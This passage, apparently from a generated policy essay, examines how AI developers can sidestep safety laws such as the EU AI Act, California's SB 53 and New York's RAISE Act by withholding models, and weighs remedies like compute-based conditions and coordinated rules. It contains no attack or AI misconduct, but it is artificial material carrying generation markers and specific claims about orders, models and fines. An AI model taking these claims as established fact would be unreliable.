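In the example, Europeans are worse off because attackers elsewhere still have the model while European defenders don't. Withholding it would help if most of the attackers were in Europe or if defenders gained little from the model. It would also help if the developer withheld the model everywhere until it had better safeguards.

Geography matters even less once a developer publishes a model's weights. The Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk from the safety duties, and publishing one in a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market. A developer might try to avoid the duties with a licence that excludes Europeans. Companies with lawyers would obey the licence, but a criminal would download the model anyway and could remove its safeguards with further training. The Commission could not recall the copies already on people's computers.

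### Rules that attach to the developer

American states have written safety laws that are instead triggered by training a model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state.

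California's SB 53 explicitly covers the "internal use" of frontier models, while Pistillo has to argue in a long memorandum that European law does too. Under SB 53, large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from that use and send the state regular summaries of their assessments. A developer in San Francisco can't avoid these duties by withholding a model from Californian customers, or from all customers.

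California's SB 53 has a wider reach than the AI Act, but it is a weaker law. It mostly requires developers to write a plan, publish it and follow it. The state cannot order a developer to withdraw a model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine 300 times as large under the AI Act. California's leverage comes from the information it collects and from its courts' power over companies based there, so it has less leverage over a developer in Hangzhou.

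New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would have reached more than models sold there, but it still required a connection to the state. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law.

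A federal law would be harder to avoid than a state law, because a developer could not escape it by moving from California to Texas. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of several proposals then before Congress. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. But Congress has not passed the bill, and a federal law could also replace stronger state rules, which might leave the public with less protection than it has now if the federal law were weak.

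### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could control access to a model without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic, which had released Fable only that week, disabled both models that night for all its customers, including Americans. It said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

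Anthropic could have blocked users outside the United States with a geofence. Identifying foreigners inside the country would have been much harder, because an AI company usually knows a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship. In Bradford's terms, the order was non-divisible, at least at such short notice, so a restriction on foreigners cut off Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig sees the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

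The US government's leverage had little to do with the size of its market. A developer can leave Europe if the Commission asks too much, but Anthropic had no such choice, because its offices, its staff and much of its computing power were in the United States. The Commerce Department also restricted which Anthropic employees could use the models. European officials can do that only if they establish that their rules cover internal deployment.

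However, the order restricted who could use the models and did not make either one safer. The AI Act and SB 53, by contrast, address how developers manage risk. A government that mainly wants to keep a technological lead might be content for its own citizens to use a badly tested model. By September, at least one foreign body, ENISA, had access again and was testing Mythos 5.

The order showed that Europeans can lose access to a model without any European regulator being involved. GovAI's researchers think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This also complicates the EU's bargaining position, because a concession on safety rules does not guarantee continued access if the US government can withdraw a model overnight.

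### Ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy would be to start the duties when a developer trains a model above the threshold, whether or not it plans to sell the model. The EU could not easily enforce this against a company with no European business, but it could make compliance a condition of selling *any* general-purpose model in Europe. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year there, and a new model would add €100 million. If the safety duties for the new model cost €150 million, the developer is better off withholding it under the current rules. If the duties applied even to withheld models, the developer would have to pay the €150 million or give up the €2 billion.

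The objection is that the EU would be regulating what an American company does in America with a product no European can buy. The American government would probably treat this as a trade dispute and might retaliate. The rule would also not cover developers that sell nothing in Europe, which could include the most careless ones. California can apply such a rule to its own companies much more easily, so this remedy may work best where developers train their models.

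Several governments could adopt the same safety duties, so that a developer would have to give up all of those governments' markets to avoid the duties. Suppose a model would earn €150 million in the EU, €60 million in Japan, €50 million in the UK and €40 million in South Korea, and that meeting the common duties costs €250 million. No single market would earn enough to cover that cost, but together they would earn €300 million, so the developer complies.

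Such an agreement would be fragile. If Japan dropped the duties, the developer could sell there freely, and the other three markets would be worth only €240 million, so it would stay out of them. Each government can get the model sooner by dropping the duties first, and the developer has an incentive to point this out. Governments might avoid the problem by agreeing on duties that cost very little, but those would also achieve less.

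Clearer guidance before a launch would help most when a company is willing to comply but doesn't know how. The Commission already has some ways to provide it. It can agree on binding commitments with a developer before resorting to orders. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

A regulator that reassures a developer in advance may find it awkward to act if the model turns out to be dangerous. Ireland's data protection regulator avoided this by refusing to approve LinkedIn's plans, which left LinkedIn without the certainty it wanted. Guidance also doesn't help with a model that the developer never intends to sell, because there is no launch to ask about.

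Governments could attach safety conditions to computing power, for example by requiring data centres to identify customers who train very large models and to refuse those without a safety plan. Developers need chips to train even the models they withhold from European customers, so the rule would also cover models meant only for internal use, and it would apply before anyone could misuse them.

This remedy favours the governments that control the supply of chips and data centres, above all the American government. The EU could set conditions for data centres on its own territory, but developers could train elsewhere. It has more influence through ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. But ASML sells to chipmakers, not AI developers, and restricting its sales would raise the price of chips for all developers, however careful they are. Any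 fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then in about three years and four months a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today while staying below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.
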